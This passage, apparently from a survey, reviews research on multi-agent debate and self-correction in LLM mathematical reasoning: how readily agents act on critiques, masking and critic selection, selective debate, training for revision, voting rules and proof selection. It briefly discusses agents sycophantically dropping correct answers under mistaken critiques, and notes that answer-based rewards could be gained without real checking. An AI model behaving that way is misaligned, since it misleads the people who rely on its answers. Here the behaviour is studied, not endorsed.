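*Detection Without Correction* (Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade, 2026) reports how often agents were wrong after changing an answer during debate or self-correction. Across 14 sets of runs, between 53 and 94 percent of the new answers were wrong. When gpt-oss-120b debated 262 of the harder MATH problems, the figure was 73 percent, close to the 69 percent for changes that followed correct warnings in the Argonne discussion, which used the same model.

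These percentages make revision look more harmful than it is, because replacing one wrong answer with another doesn't lower accuracy. When GPT-4.1 debated AIME problems, 84 percent of its changed answers were wrong, yet agents' accuracy rose from 36.7 to 45.2 percent. Nilayam and colleagues also count every change, so an agent that goes through several wrong answers adds several failures to the total.

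Better critiques help, but solvers still don't make full use of them. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Friction*, gave a feedback model the reference answer and, where available, the full solution. Its feedback described the solver's errors without revealing the answer, and the solver had up to ten attempts. On AIME 2024, Llama 4 Maverick eventually solved 73.3 percent of the problems, 26.7 percentage points more than when the feedback only marked its answers wrong. Even so, the best models' final accuracy on AIME was 15 to 25 points below what full use of the feedback should have allowed.

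Jiang and colleagues had another model, o4-mini, sort the remaining errors by cause. It attributed all of Claude 3.7's remaining AIME errors to resistance to feedback, rather than to poor feedback or a problem with the question. But the sorting had no separate category for solvers that tried to follow the advice but couldn't do the mathematics. The number of errors was also small, since the contest has only 30 problems. Overconfidence doesn't seem to be the cause, since solvers that were more confident in their first answers were no harder to correct.

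### The price of openness

A protocol that leads models to act readily on correct critiques may also lead them to act on mistaken ones. In the Argonne experiment, when a reviewer wrongly criticised a correct answer, the pipeline kept the answer 92 percent of the time and the discussion kept it 71 percent of the time. The discussion also produced more false alarms (the published rates imply roughly 2,900, compared with 850 in the pipeline).

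The discussion repaired about 1,490 wrong candidates after correct warnings and lost about 840 right ones after false alarms. The pipeline repaired about 270 and lost about 70. These counts include several reviews of the same problem, but they suggest that the discussion's openness helped more than it hurt here.

Over a whole internal attempt, the discussion corrected 25.7 percent of wrong candidates and made 6.5 percent of right ones wrong. At those rates, discussion would lower accuracy if more than about 80 percent of candidates were already right. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) found a similar trade-off when agents revised alone. Llama 3.1 8B gained 25.5 points on GSM8K even though revision made 19.1 percent of its correct answers wrong.

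An agent can avoid every harmful change by ignoring all criticism, so *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026), a study of agent tasks outside mathematics, scores corrections and resistance to false alarms together. One simple combined score averages the share of criticised wrong answers that end up right and the share of criticised right answers that stay right. An agent that ignored all criticism would score 50 percent, the Argonne pipeline 49 percent and the discussion 50 percent. Both protocols still gained from review because most of the criticised answers at Argonne were wrong, whereas the average gives right and wrong answers equal weight.

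Low uptake can also hide a bad reviewer. In Tanveer's experiment, the solver's own model, acting as reviewer, rejected 18 correct answers. The solver kept 15 of them and changed the other three to wrong answers. In one case, it had correctly counted 17 circles but changed its answer to 7 after the reviewer cited an irrelevant theorem about triangles. If the solver had also abandoned the other 15 answers, its final accuracy would have been 43 percent instead of 58, below the 52 percent it reached without review.

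### How much of the accuracy gap comes from uptake

The strongest evidence against uptake as the main explanation comes from a repeat of the Argonne experiment with a different model, Google's open Gemma 3 27B. Yang and colleagues ran all four protocols on 835 problems and kept the same grader.

| Protocol | Right on first submission (%) | Right within three submissions (%) | Precision (%) | Uptake (%) | Repair (%) |
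|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 42.6 | 42.6 | – | – | – |
| Lone agent with retries | 42.5 | 60.5 | – | – | – |
| Pipeline | 43.4 | 65.6 | 88.1 | 9.2 | 0.9 |
| Peer discussion | 38.3 | 58.7 | 72.2 | 74.2 | 17.4 |

The discussion again had much higher uptake and repair, but it solved fewer problems than the pipeline, and its first submissions were correct less often than single attempts were. It also made 130 model calls per problem, against the pipeline's 23. Yang and colleagues conclude that uptake matters but that it can't predict on its own which protocol will do better, and the Gemma results support that narrower claim.

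With gpt-oss-120b, reviews in the discussion also seem to have started from better candidates. Judging by the published rates, about 59 percent of the discussion's candidates were right when internal review began, compared with 36 percent of the pipeline's. Review then added 6.7 points in the discussion and 5.8 in the pipeline. The starting figures include retries, and the pipeline retried more problems, so part of the 23-point difference comes from which problems were left to retry. But the discussion could also draw on three peers' proposals from the first poll, as it did in the problem about the numbers 1 to 1024.

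If the pipeline had started with the discussion's candidates, and had corrected wrong ones and spoiled right ones at its own rates, review would have added only about 2.4 points. By this estimate, the discussion's handling of critiques was worth around 4 points, and its better starting candidates may have been worth at least as much. The two protocols also differ in their prompts, memory, number of rounds and approval rules, so the experiment can't attribute the gap to any one of these differences.

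The pipeline's accuracy is also uncertain because its success rates imply about 1.46 submissions per problem, but it called the grader an average of 2.19 times per problem. The two numbers match for the lone agent and the discussion. If the extra calls gave the pipeline's agents information before they submitted, the pipeline's first-submission score is too high, and the discussion's lead is larger than measured.

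The experiment also doesn't show that either protocol makes better use of computation than independent attempts, because Yang and colleagues didn't test a vote among such attempts using the same amount of computation. The lone agent's result can't replace that comparison, because the discussion used almost 13 times as many tokens and the lone agent used extra tokens only after the grader had rejected an answer.

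## Can protocols or training make agents yield only to sound arguments?

Agents in the peer discussion at Argonne acted on nearly every correct critique, but they also gave up many correct answers when a critique wrongly reported an error. A better design would get agents to change their answers only when an argument is sound. In terms of the drift theorem, an exchange has to add more weight to right answers than the agents' current beliefs would. Some researchers have tried to achieve this by changing which solutions agents read, what they write to one another, and when they debate, while others have trained the models.

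### Hiding solutions that look wrong

One remedy is to remove unreliable solutions before the next round of debate. Tian, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested two ways of doing this in *Multi-Agent Debate with Memory Masking*, using three agents and two rounds. In the self-rating version, the model marks each solution from the previous round "YES", "NO" or "NOT SURE". The program deletes those marked "NO" and handles those marked "NOT SURE" according to a setting. In the other version, the program keeps only the solution with the lowest perplexity.

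Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a model. For a text of n tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, it is

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + … + ln pₙ)/n)

Two tokens with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.125 have a perplexity of 4. Low perplexity often accompanies confidence, but it doesn't show that the mathematics is correct. In the coat problem, the claim that a 20 percent rise and a 20 percent cut cancel out may be the most predictable text, in which case the program would delete A's correct solution.

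Tian and colleagues justify masking with a simple model, in which an agent that reads N wrong solutions answers correctly with probability e^(−αN). With α = 0.5, removing one of two wrong solutions raises this probability from 37 to 61 percent. But the formula leaves out correct solutions, so it can't show how deleting one by mistake would hurt accuracy. It also implies that an agent with nothing to read is certain to be right.

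| Model and benchmark | Vote of six (%) | Plain debate (%) | Lowest perplexity kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH | 82.0 | 71.2 | 80.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GSM8K | 96.4 | 95.2 | 95.4 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B, MATH | 44.4 | 38.6 | 39.8 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B, GSM8K | 88.8 | 81.2 | 82.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | 83.6 | 91.8 | 89.0 |

With the two models trained for mathematics, masking scored higher than plain debate, by 9 points in one case, but the vote scored higher than both. The vote used about half as many tokens as plain debate, and perplexity masking used 60 to 72 percent as many. With the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, plain debate scored highest on GSM8K.

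Self-rating works worst on hard problems, where it would be most useful. Qwen2.5-7B caught every wrong solution on 71 percent of GSM8K problems and 40 percent of MATH problems, but on no more than 7 percent of AIME problems.

Other groups have had mixed results with masking. *Remember and Reweight* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested it with three small models on four benchmarks, one of them mathematical. With every model, masking's average score was 4 to 7 points below that of plain debate. Wu and colleagues found almost no difference between perplexity masking and plain debate on mathematics with Qwen3-8B, but self-rating beat plain debate by about 3 points in their tests with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Stronger models may be better at spotting wrong solutions.

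Jin and colleagues prefer to keep every solution and label its author's reliability. Their agents store past debates along with who turned out to be right. When a new debate resembles a stored one, the program compares each agent's current solution with what that agent wrote then:

reliability = (sum of similarity × past correctness)/(sum of similarity)

Each past solution is scored 1 if it was correct and 0 if it was not. If an agent's solution has a similarity of 0.9 to a past success and 0.6 to a past failure, its reliability is 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6) = 0.6. The program marks solutions above 0.55 as high confidence and those below 0.45 as low confidence.

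The labels had some of the intended effect on the 134 hardest problems in MATH500. On problems where most Qwen2.5-7B agents started out wrong, the labels lowered the rate at which agents gave up right answers from 29.4 to 22.2 percent and raised the rate at which they corrected wrong ones from 9.5 to 12.7 percent. But the full method, which also shows agents the stored debates, solved only one, three and four more problems than plain debate with the three models. With two of the models, it tied with a vote among independent attempts. The method also needs past problems with known outcomes, and a solution that resembles a past success can still contain a new mistake.

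### Choosing whom each agent hears

A protocol can also limit each agent to a few well-chosen critics. Feng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *PEAR*, had five agents debate for five rounds, with each agent receiving critiques from two others. Before each round, a program scores possible arrangements of critics and recipients:

score = 0.4T − 0.7I − 0.7L

T is the share of pairs in which the critic and recipient disagree, the critic rates its confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5, and the recipient rates its own at 3 or less. I is the critics' average past influence, based on how often other agents accepted their critiques. L penalises critics with a confidence of 1 or 2. The program then picks an arrangement at random, favouring those with high scores.

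The rule is meant to send confident dissent to unsure agents without letting one persuasive agent dominate. In the coat problem, it favours A as B's critic if A's confidence is 4 and B's is 3, and B as A's critic if those numbers are swapped. It therefore relies on agents being more confident when they are right, which was only weakly true of the small models that Zhu and colleagues tested.

The table averages the scores of six models, using 100 or 200 problems per benchmark.

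| Method | MATH500 (%) | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 25.3 | 81.8 |
| Majority vote | 29.7 | 82.7 |
| Debate, every agent hears all the others | 38.1 | 90.0 |
| Debate, two random critics | 39.8 | 90.7 |
| Debate, two chosen critics | 46.0 | 94.7 |

Choosing critics rather than picking them at random added 6 points on MATH500 and 4 on GSM8K. Across all benchmarks, including two outside mathematics, agents with chosen critics gave up 9.6 percent of their right answers per update, compared with 11.5 percent with random critics. They corrected 33.9 percent of their wrong answers, compared with 31.8 percent with random critics.

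The gain may be smaller than it appears in the table. On all 500 problems of MATH500, the method scored 44.2 percent with Qwen2.5-14B, against 42.0 percent for the best fixed arrangement. With Llama 3.1 8B, the scores were 29.8 and 29.0 percent. The paper says its significance tests also use the full benchmark, but it reports different scores there for the same models, with gaps of 6.6 and 3.0 points.

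Debate's large lead over voting does not show that it uses computation better, because the debates used about 32,300 tokens per problem, at least ten times as many as the vote. Feng and colleagues also limited every response to 512 tokens, which is too short for many competition problems. Under this limit, Claude Haiku 4.5 solved only 28.5 percent of the MATH500 problems in one attempt, whereas the small open model Qwen3-8B solved 70.8 percent in Wu and colleagues' tests. A debating agent gets another 512 tokens every round and can build on its earlier work.

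Wu and colleagues replace the fixed scoring rule with a learned one, leaving the debating models unchanged. After each round, a program measures how similar each pair of solutions is, on a scale from 0 to 1. If agent i's solution has similarity eᵢⱼ to agent j's, Eᵢ is the sum of these similarities over all its peers, and V is the number of agents, then

weight on peer j = eᵢⱼ/(V + Eᵢ)

uncertainty = V/(V + Eᵢ)

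If A's solution to the coat problem has a similarity of 0.5 to each of the others, E is 1. A's uncertainty is then 3/4, and each peer gets a weight of 1/8. A small neural network takes these numbers for all the agents and sets which agents read which others in the next round. A second network controls each agent's temperature and a related sampling setting. Training rewards both networks when the final answer is right.

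These numbers don't show which side is right. B and C would look just as similar if they shared the correct answer and A were wrong. The networks can learn when reading peers tends to help, and perhaps which agents tend to be reliable, but they can't check an argument. Still, the results with Qwen3-8B are good. Wu and colleagues trained the networks on GSM8K, so the other three benchmarks also test whether the learned rule works beyond it.

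| Benchmark | One attempt (%) | Vote of 16 (%) | Plain debate (%) | Learned selection (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 91.5 | 93.5 | 93.5 | 94.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 30.0 | 36.7 | 30.0 | 36.7 |
| GSM-Hard | 57.0 | 60.3 | 61.5 | 73.5 |
| MATH500 | 70.8 | 75.8 | 76.3 | 85.0 |
| Average | 62.3 | 66.6 | 65.3 | 72.3 |
| Tokens per problem | 1,500 | 23,700 | 33,500 | 10,900 |

Learned selection beat the vote by an average of 5.7 points with less than half the tokens, the largest lead over a vote among the protocols in this section. Nearly all of that lead came from GSM-Hard and MATH500. Accuracy fell when Wu and colleagues stopped the agents from reading one another at all, so the exchange seems to have helped. But the vote didn't use the learned sampling settings, which may explain part of the gap.

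With Claude Sonnet 4.5, learned selection raised the AIME 2024 score from 60.0 percent in plain debate to 76.7 percent, a gain of five problems out of 30. The test did not include voting as a baseline.

### Asking for the wrong step

Feng and colleagues also instruct each critic to identify the first incorrect step in the recipient's solution, if there is one, and correct only that step. The recipient then accepts or rejects each critique separately. It sees the critiques but not a list of everyone's answers, so it has less chance to follow the majority. Feng and colleagues didn't test the same choice of critics without the first-error instruction, so the instruction's own effect is unknown.

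Bao and colleagues ran controls for their advice step, in which four agents exchange 12 messages before each revision. Agents can use a message to support the recipient's reasoning, dispute a step, refine an argument or ask a question. The recipient also sees everyone's solutions and may ignore the advice. In two of the controls, agents wrote just as many messages but didn't address them to particular peers.

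| What agents get before revising | Agent accuracy on AIME (%) |
|---|---|
| Peers' solutions only | 29.8 |
| The same, with a prompt to evaluate them | 30.4 |
| General notes on all the solutions | 31.5 |
| Three critiques of their own solution, by themselves | 33.3 |
| Advice from each peer | 35.4 |

Self-critique alone produced 3.5 of the 5.6 points gained. The remaining points, roughly 2, are about as large as the variation between repeated runs. Peer advice helped more on graduate-level science questions, where it added 3.9 points and self-critique added less than half a point.

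The advice helped mainly when the correct agents were in the minority. When exactly one of the four agents was right on an AIME problem, advice raised the chance that at least two were right in the next round from 25 to 55 percent. On problems where at most one agent started out right, it raised final accuracy from 7.6 to 14.7 percent. Where two agents started out right, 93.4 percent of the final answers were correct with or without advice.

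In plain debate, a right answer was slightly more likely to become wrong than a wrong one was to become right. With advice, a change from wrong to right was about twice as likely as the reverse. A protocol that makes agents respond to reasons should have this effect, but self-critique might also have changed the ratio. Bao and colleagues used 20 solutions and 48 messages of advice per problem, and they didn't compare the result with a vote that used the same amount of compute.

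### Debating only when unsure

Yoa and colleagues avoid harmful exchanges by skipping most debates. One agent, the leader, solves the problem first. If the model gave every token of its final answer a high probability and the alternatives were unlikely, the system returns that answer without a debate.

Otherwise, a "devil's advocate" attacks the solution and the leader revises it. If the leader is still unsure, another agent offers hints, and after that an "expert" may explain what the leader has missed. The prompts forbid these helpers from giving their own answers, so the leader has no answer to copy and must work from the reasons it receives.

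| Model and benchmark | One attempt (%) | Vote of seven (%) | Plain debate (%) | Debate when unsure (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, MATH500 | 80.0 | 86.4 | 74.8 | 87.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, hardest MATH problems | 55.7 | 56.7 | 56.0 | 57.1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, MATH500 | 73.0 | 73.8 | 73.8 | 74.2 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, hardest MATH problems | 79.8 | 84.7 | 86.4 | 86.6 |

Selective debate scored 0.4 to 1.9 points above the vote while using roughly a quarter of the tokens or fewer. These scores need some caution because GPT-4.1 mini did better on the hardest MATH problems than on MATH500, which includes easier ones. This is possibly because the prompt asked for a plain number, while many MATH answers are expressions.

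Yoa and colleagues also ran the procedure five times per problem with Gemini and took a vote. This scored 88.0 percent with 5,400 tokens per problem, while the ordinary vote of seven scored 86.4 percent with 5,200. Few studies of debate match the token budgets this closely. But the difference is only eight problems out of 500, so it may be partly luck.

This design fails when the leader is confident but wrong, because no other agent checks its answer. On MATH500, 14.5 percent of final answers in which every token had a probability of at least 0.99 were still wrong. If the leader in the coat problem assumes with high confidence that equal percentages cancel, it returns 96 and the devil's advocate never receives the solution. A stricter threshold catches more such cases but requires debating more problems. With GPT-4.1 mini, raising the share of problems debated from 22.6 to 42.8 percent improved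 accuracy from 74.2 to 75.1 percent.

Some errors also survive the debate. The leader may acknowledge a real flaw but fail to find the correct solution, like the executor at Argonne. Yoa and colleagues prove that selective debate improves accuracy on average, but they assume that debate helps when a helper has a good solution and does no harm when no helper has one. The proof therefore doesn't show that the leader can resist a bad argument.

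### Rewarding correct revisions

All these protocols use models without further training. Most reasoning models were trained to solve problems alone, with little practice in comparing two solutions that disagree. In *Learning from Self-Debate*, Liu and colleagues add this practice to reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce responses that earn a reward.

The model first writes several solutions to a problem with a known answer. The program picks two that reach different answers and puts both in a new prompt, and the model answers the problem again. Training rewards correct answers in both rounds, so the same model learns to solve problems and to revise its solutions.

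For the coat problem, the second prompt might contain one solution ending in 100 and another ending in 96. Each answer appears once, so the model can't earn the reward by following the majority. If one of the solutions is right, copying one at random will earn the reward half the time. To do better, the model has to find a difference that tends to go with being right, and checking the arithmetic is the most dependable way to find one. If both solutions are wrong, it can earn the reward only by finding a new answer.

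But the reward depends on the answer, not on the reason for choosing it, so a model could learn to prefer solutions that look like its usual correct ones without checking them. Practice with one solution on each side also doesn't directly teach an agent to hold out against three peers that agree with one another. If agents were instead rewarded for convincing a judge, a wrong answer could earn a reward too.

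A higher score after debate doesn't by itself show that a model has become better at revising. If agents start out right with probability p, give up right answers at rate h and correct wrong ones at rate b, their accuracy after the exchange is

p(1 − h) + (1 − p)b

Suppose that before training p is 0.6, h is 0.1 and b is 0.2, so accuracy after debate is 62 percent. If training raises only p, to 0.7, accuracy after debate rises to 69 percent, entirely because the agents are better at solving problems alone. If training also lowers h to 0.05 and raises b to 0.3, accuracy reaches 75.5 percent, and the additional 6.5 points come from better revision. Liu and colleagues report improvement in both solo solving and debate, as one would expect from the two rewards. Their trained agents still spread a wrong answer in the algebra problem described earlier, so the training made such failures rarer but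 did not eliminate them.

### Useful disagreement and noise

Agents can disagree because they have different ideas about a problem or because each is guessing. Debate can help in the first case, since one idea may be better, but in the second the agents have little to learn from one another. In *Epistemic Gain, Aleatoric Cost*, Qiao and colleagues call the first source of uncertainty epistemic and the second aleatoric.

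The usual way to make this separation uses entropy. If an agent gives answer y with probability p(y), the entropy of its answers is H(p) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y). It is zero when the agent always gives the same answer and 1 bit when it is evenly split between two. For several agents, let p̄ be the average of their probabilities. Then

H(p̄) = average of H(pᵢ) + disagreement between agents

The left side is the total uncertainty. The average entropy of the individual agents is the aleatoric part, and the disagreement between them is the epistemic part.

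If one agent always answers 100 and another always answers 96, the total uncertainty is 1 bit, all of it epistemic. If both agents answer 100 half the time and 96 the other half, the total is still 1 bit, but all aleatoric. One answer from each agent isn't enough to tell these cases apart, because two guessing agents also disagree half the time. The program needs either several samples from each agent or the models' probabilities.

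Qiao and colleagues use the separation to guide reinforcement learning with several agents. The training encourages agents to use the information in their peers' solutions and to reduce the noise in their own. This should reduce random switching between answers, which was common in the experiments of Hao and colleagues. But both kinds of uncertainty would also fall to zero if A gave in and all three agents became certain of the wrong answer, 96, so the training also needs a reward for correct answers.

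### Training without reference answers

Reference answers are not always available, so *Debate, Train, Evolve* (Srivastava, Bi and colleagues, 2025) uses debates to train a model without them. Several agents debate a problem, and a single model then trains on the transcripts, using the group's final answer in place of a reference answer.

This training rewards any error the group agrees on. If the coat debate ends in 96, solutions that cancel the percentages become more likely, and the next debate on a similar problem will probably be more one-sided. Keeping only unanimous debates doesn't remove the danger, since Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's agents were unanimously wrong far more often after debating than when they answered independently. Agreement among independent attempts may be a safer training signal than agreement after a debate.

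A model can improve by learning from a group that is sometimes wrong. Suppose single attempts are right 60 percent of the time and the group is right 70 percent of the time. A model that learned to give the group's answers would gain 10 points on those problems, because it would reach in one attempt the accuracy that had taken several. It might gain more on new problems if it also learned better methods. Both gains would be in solving problems alone. Finding out whether the model had also become better at telling a sound argument from a popular one would require a separate test, such as showing it one correct solution alongside several wrong ones that agree.

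## How is the final answer or proof chosen?

At the end of a debate, the system has to return one answer, and it may discard a correct solution that the agents have already found. If the answer is a number, the system can count votes. If the answer is a proof, a model usually has to judge which attempt is best, unless the agents write in a formal language that a proof checker can read.

### Voting on short answers

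A protocol can use a majority vote or a unanimity rule like the one at Argonne. It can also use approval voting, where each agent marks every answer it finds acceptable, or ranked voting, where each agent orders the answers by preference.

These rules can return different answers from the same opinions. Suppose seven agents rank three candidate answers, A, B and C:

| Number of agents | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
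|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 2 | C | B | A |

A wins the majority vote because it has the most first places, but four of the seven agents rank it last. A Borda count uses the whole ranking, giving 3 points for a first place, 2 for a second and 1 for a third:

A = 3 × 3 + 4 × 1 = 13

B = 3 × 2 + 2 × 3 + 2 × 2 = 16

C = 3 × 1 + 2 × 2 + 2 × 3 = 13

B wins because four of the seven agents prefer it to A and five prefer it to C, although only two put it first. Instant-runoff voting instead removes the answer with the fewest first places and passes each of its ballots to that agent's next choice. Here B and C tie for the fewest, and whichever one the program keeps beats A by four votes to three.

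B could still be wrong, because the three agents that chose A may have done the calculation properly while the other four guessed. A second choice is useful only if agents can tell which other answers are plausible, and an agent that has just derived one number may have no good reason to rank the rest. Ranking also makes no difference with only two candidates. In the coat problem, two of the three agents would rank 96 above 100, so 96 would still win.

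### Experiments with voting rules

Ranked ballots have helped small models on multiple-choice math problems. In *Ranked Voting based Self-Consistency of Large Language Models*, Wang, Wang and Huang (2025) had models rank the options in each of eight independent attempts, then compared three ways of counting these rankings with an ordinary vote among eight attempts. The third, reciprocal-rank voting, gives an option 1 point for a first place, 1/2 for a second and 1/3 for a third. The table shows accuracy on AQUA-RAT, a set of five-option algebra word problems.

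| Model | Majority vote (%) | Instant runoff (%) | Borda count (%) | Reciprocal rank (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 61.8 | 69.3 | 67.3 | 71.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 78.0 | 79.1 | 80.3 | 79.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 36.2 | 44.5 | 42.5 | 42.9 |

All three ranked rules beat the majority vote with all three models, by 1 to 9 points, and none of the three was consistently best. Some of the gain may come from the prompt rather than the way votes are counted, because ranking five options makes a model consider each one before it answers. The agents also worked alone from a given list of options. On an open question, they would have to generate the alternatives themselves or take them from other agents.

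Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *Voting or Consensus?*, compared seven rules in actual debates, although none of their six tasks was mathematical. Three copies of Llama 3 8B, each playing a different expert, discussed every question. Three of the rules required over half, over two-thirds, or all of the agents, respectively, to agree on one solution. The other four were simple, ranked, approval and cumulative voting. In cumulative voting, each agent divides 25 points among the answers. The table gives the average score for each family of rules, leaving out approval voting.

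| Task | One agent | Voting | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 53.1 | 51.7 | 54.0 |
| MMLU-Pro | 32.2 | 31.1 | 36.0 |
| GPQA | 29.9 | 29.7 | 31.0 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (reading comprehension) | 53.8 | 56.7 | 43.6 |
| StrategyQA (multi-step questions) | 55.5 | 58.6 | 58.4 |
| MuSR (murder mysteries) | 29.5 | 54.8 | 28.4 |

Kaesberg and colleagues conclude that voting suits reasoning tasks, where it led by an average of 13.2 points, and that consensus suits knowledge tasks, where it led by 2.8. But almost all of the 13.2 points come from SQuAD and MuSR, and voting and consensus tied on StrategyQA. Voting debates also lasted longer, averaging 3.4 rounds compared with 1.4 for consensus, because agents could not vote before the third round. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the decision rule from the effect of longer discussion.

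Simple, cumulative and ranked voting performed similarly, with average scores of 47.6, 47.7 and 46.1 over the six tasks. Approval voting failed to produce a decision in 59 percent of cases because the agents often approved every answer, leaving all the answers tied. Du and colleagues had noticed the same tendency to agree in their debates, and approval voting makes it worse by letting agents avoid choosing.

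### Ballots before and after criticism

A system can also hold a vote before the agents read one another's critiques and again afterwards, to see how much discussion changed their preferences. Qiu and Gill (2026), in *Voting Protocols as Coordination Mechanisms for Role-Constrained Multi-Agent Tutoring Systems*, did this with simulated students of science and programming. Four agents with different teaching roles each proposed a reply to the student. They then reviewed all four proposals, revised their own and voted on which reply to send. In both votes, the program hid who wrote each proposal and shuffled the labels, so agents couldn't vote for a proposal just because it carried their own name.

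The measure compares each proposal's share of the vote in the two ballots:

vote shift = ½ × (sum of the absolute changes in share)

The shift is 0 if no share changes and 1 if all the support moves to proposals that had none. In one cumulative vote, the four proposals had 28, 34, 7 and 31 of the 100 points before the discussion, and 24, 25, 16 and 35 after it. The changes of 4, 9, 9 and 4 points add up to 26, and half of that is 13 points, so the shift was 0.13. This small shift changed the winner from the second proposal to the fourth.

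The average shift ranged from 0.08 in cumulative voting to 0.41 in simple voting. Much of that difference comes from the ballot format, since a quarter of the total support moves when one of four agents changes a simple vote. Under every rule, the proposal that led at first lost the final vote in 56 to 70 percent of turns.

These figures don't show how often a critique persuaded an agent. The agents had revised their proposals between the ballots, so some votes may have changed because the proposals had improved. The measure can also miss changes that cancel out. If one agent in the coat problem moves from 96 to 100 while another moves from 100 to 96, the measured shift is zero.

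### Why a vote can't choose between proofs

Counting votes requires some answers to match. Two correct proofs of a theorem may not share a single sentence, so comparing their text may not produce a match. Counting conclusions can't separate right proofs from wrong ones, because every attempted proof ends in the same conclusion.

Voting on a final answer doesn't ensure that the proof is valid, because a solution can reach the right answer through invalid reasoning. For *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025), 13 experts graded more than 5,000 proofs that language models had written for competition problems. On a set of problems with numerical answers, OpenAI's o3 gave a correct proof 59.5 percent of the time, almost 30 percentage points below its final-answer accuracy.

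Proofs therefore have to be chosen another way. A judge can score each proof separately, or compare two and pick the better one. In the experiments below, the judge is a model that reads the finished proofs without seeing agents argue for them.

### Tournaments and ratings

Choosing a proof by pairwise comparison requires a rule for combining the results. A round-robin compares every proof with every other, which takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons for n proofs. A knockout removes the loser of each comparison, which takes n − 1. For 16 proofs, a round-robin takes 120 comparisons and a knockout takes 15. For 256 proofs, the numbers are 32,640 and 255.

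A knockout needs fewer comparisons than a round-robin, but a single error by the judge can eliminate the correct proof. Suppose only one of 16 proofs is correct, and the judge prefers it to a wrong proof 80 percent of the time. The correct proof must win four matches in a row, so it wins the knockout with probability 0.8⁴, or 41 percent. In a round-robin, the correct proof wins 12 of its 15 comparisons on average, and each wrong proof wins about 7. If the judge's errors are independent, the correct proof finishes first roughly three times in four.

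The knockout could use the same budget to ask the judge about each match seven times. If the errors in those seven answers were also independent, the correct proof would win each match 97 percent of the time and the whole knockout 87 percent of the time. But a judge that misses a gap in a proof once will probably miss it again, so repeating the question helps less than these percentages imply.

The Bradley–Terry model turns the results of comparisons into ratings. It gives each proof i a positive rating rᵢ, and assumes that

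probability that i beats j = rᵢ/(rᵢ + rⱼ)

The program then finds the ratings that make the observed results most likely. For example, suppose the judge compares three proofs in pairs, 15 times per pair. The first beats the second 10 times and the third 12 times, and the second beats the third 10 times. Ratings of 4, 2 and 1 fit these results exactly. Under those ratings, the first proof should win 4/6 of its comparisons against the second and 4/5 against the third, and the second should win 2/3 against the third.

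In a complete round-robin, these ratings rank the proofs in the same order as a count of wins. They are more useful when proofs face different opponents, as in a Swiss tournament, which pairs proofs with similar records. A proof that wins half its matches against opponents rated 4 is rated 4, while one that wins half its matches against opponents rated 1 is rated 1.

The ratings are relative, however. A tournament among 16 wrong proofs still has a winner, and the winner's rating doesn't show that the proof is wrong. A system needs a score or a check with a fixed standard to decide whether any proof is good enough to submit.

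### Comparing or scoring

Three research groups tested which method picks better proofs and reached different conclusions. Dekoninck and colleagues had o4-mini write eight proofs for each problem and choose among them. Choosing by score raised the share of correct proofs from 26 to 36 percent, and ranking by comparison raised it to 47 percent. On the 60 problems where experts graded all eight proofs, the Swiss tournament beat the knockout by only 3 percentage points, or about two problems. The knockout used about as many calls to the judge as scoring did, so extra calls don't explain why comparison did better.

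Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, found the opposite. Their grader, ProofGrader, uses o3 to score each proof from 0 to 7, as olympiad examiners do, and takes the median of five scores. It chose one of 16 proofs for each of 29 problems, and experts gave its choices an average score of 4.14. The choices of a grader that only labelled proofs correct or incorrect averaged 2.48, and always choosing the best proof would have averaged 4.62. ProofGrader's choices also scored higher than those made by round-robin and knockout tournaments.

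But ProofGrader had a reference solution and a marking scheme, which nobody has for an unsolved problem. Without them, o3 scored proofs much less accurately and chose worse proofs. It tended to overrate weak proofs, giving those that deserved 0 to 2 points an average of 1.7 points too many.

The average score also rewards a grader for picking a less flawed proof when none is correct. Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, point out that only 14 of these 29 problems had a proof worth at least 6 points. On the other 15, a grader could raise the average only by choosing among flawed proofs.

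Mahdavi and colleagues reran the comparison on both groups' proofs with two other judge models. They compared a round-robin with the average of 32 scores per proof and repeated everything eight times. Which method did better depended on the judge and the set of proofs. Scoring improved with more scores per proof, up to about 32. Dekoninck and colleagues seem to have scored each proof only once, which may be why comparing proofs did so well for them. The small samples are another reason for the disagreement, since one problem out of 29 is worth 3.4 points.

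Mahdavi and colleagues suggest combining the two methods, using a knockout to remove most of the candidates and then scoring the rest carefully. They cut 256 proofs to 16 with 240 comparisons and scored each survivor 32 times, for a total of 752 calls. Scoring all 256 proofs 32 times would take 8,192 calls. On a USAMO problem that their model could barely solve, this procedure picked a correct proof half the time, while a simpler selection method never did.

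Both methods depend on a judge that can recognise a flawed proof, and a judge with good average accuracy may still be unable to do so. In one test by Dekoninck and colleagues, GPT-5 judged 89 percent of proofs correctly, almost matching the 90 percent agreement between two human graders. But on the same proofs, a rule based only on the presence of the word "triangle" and a certain formatting mark was right 65 percent of the time, more often than GPT-4.1. The rule did this well because models often fail at geometry and some of the stronger ones divide their proofs with that mark. A judge can therefore do fairly well on such a test without following the mathematics.

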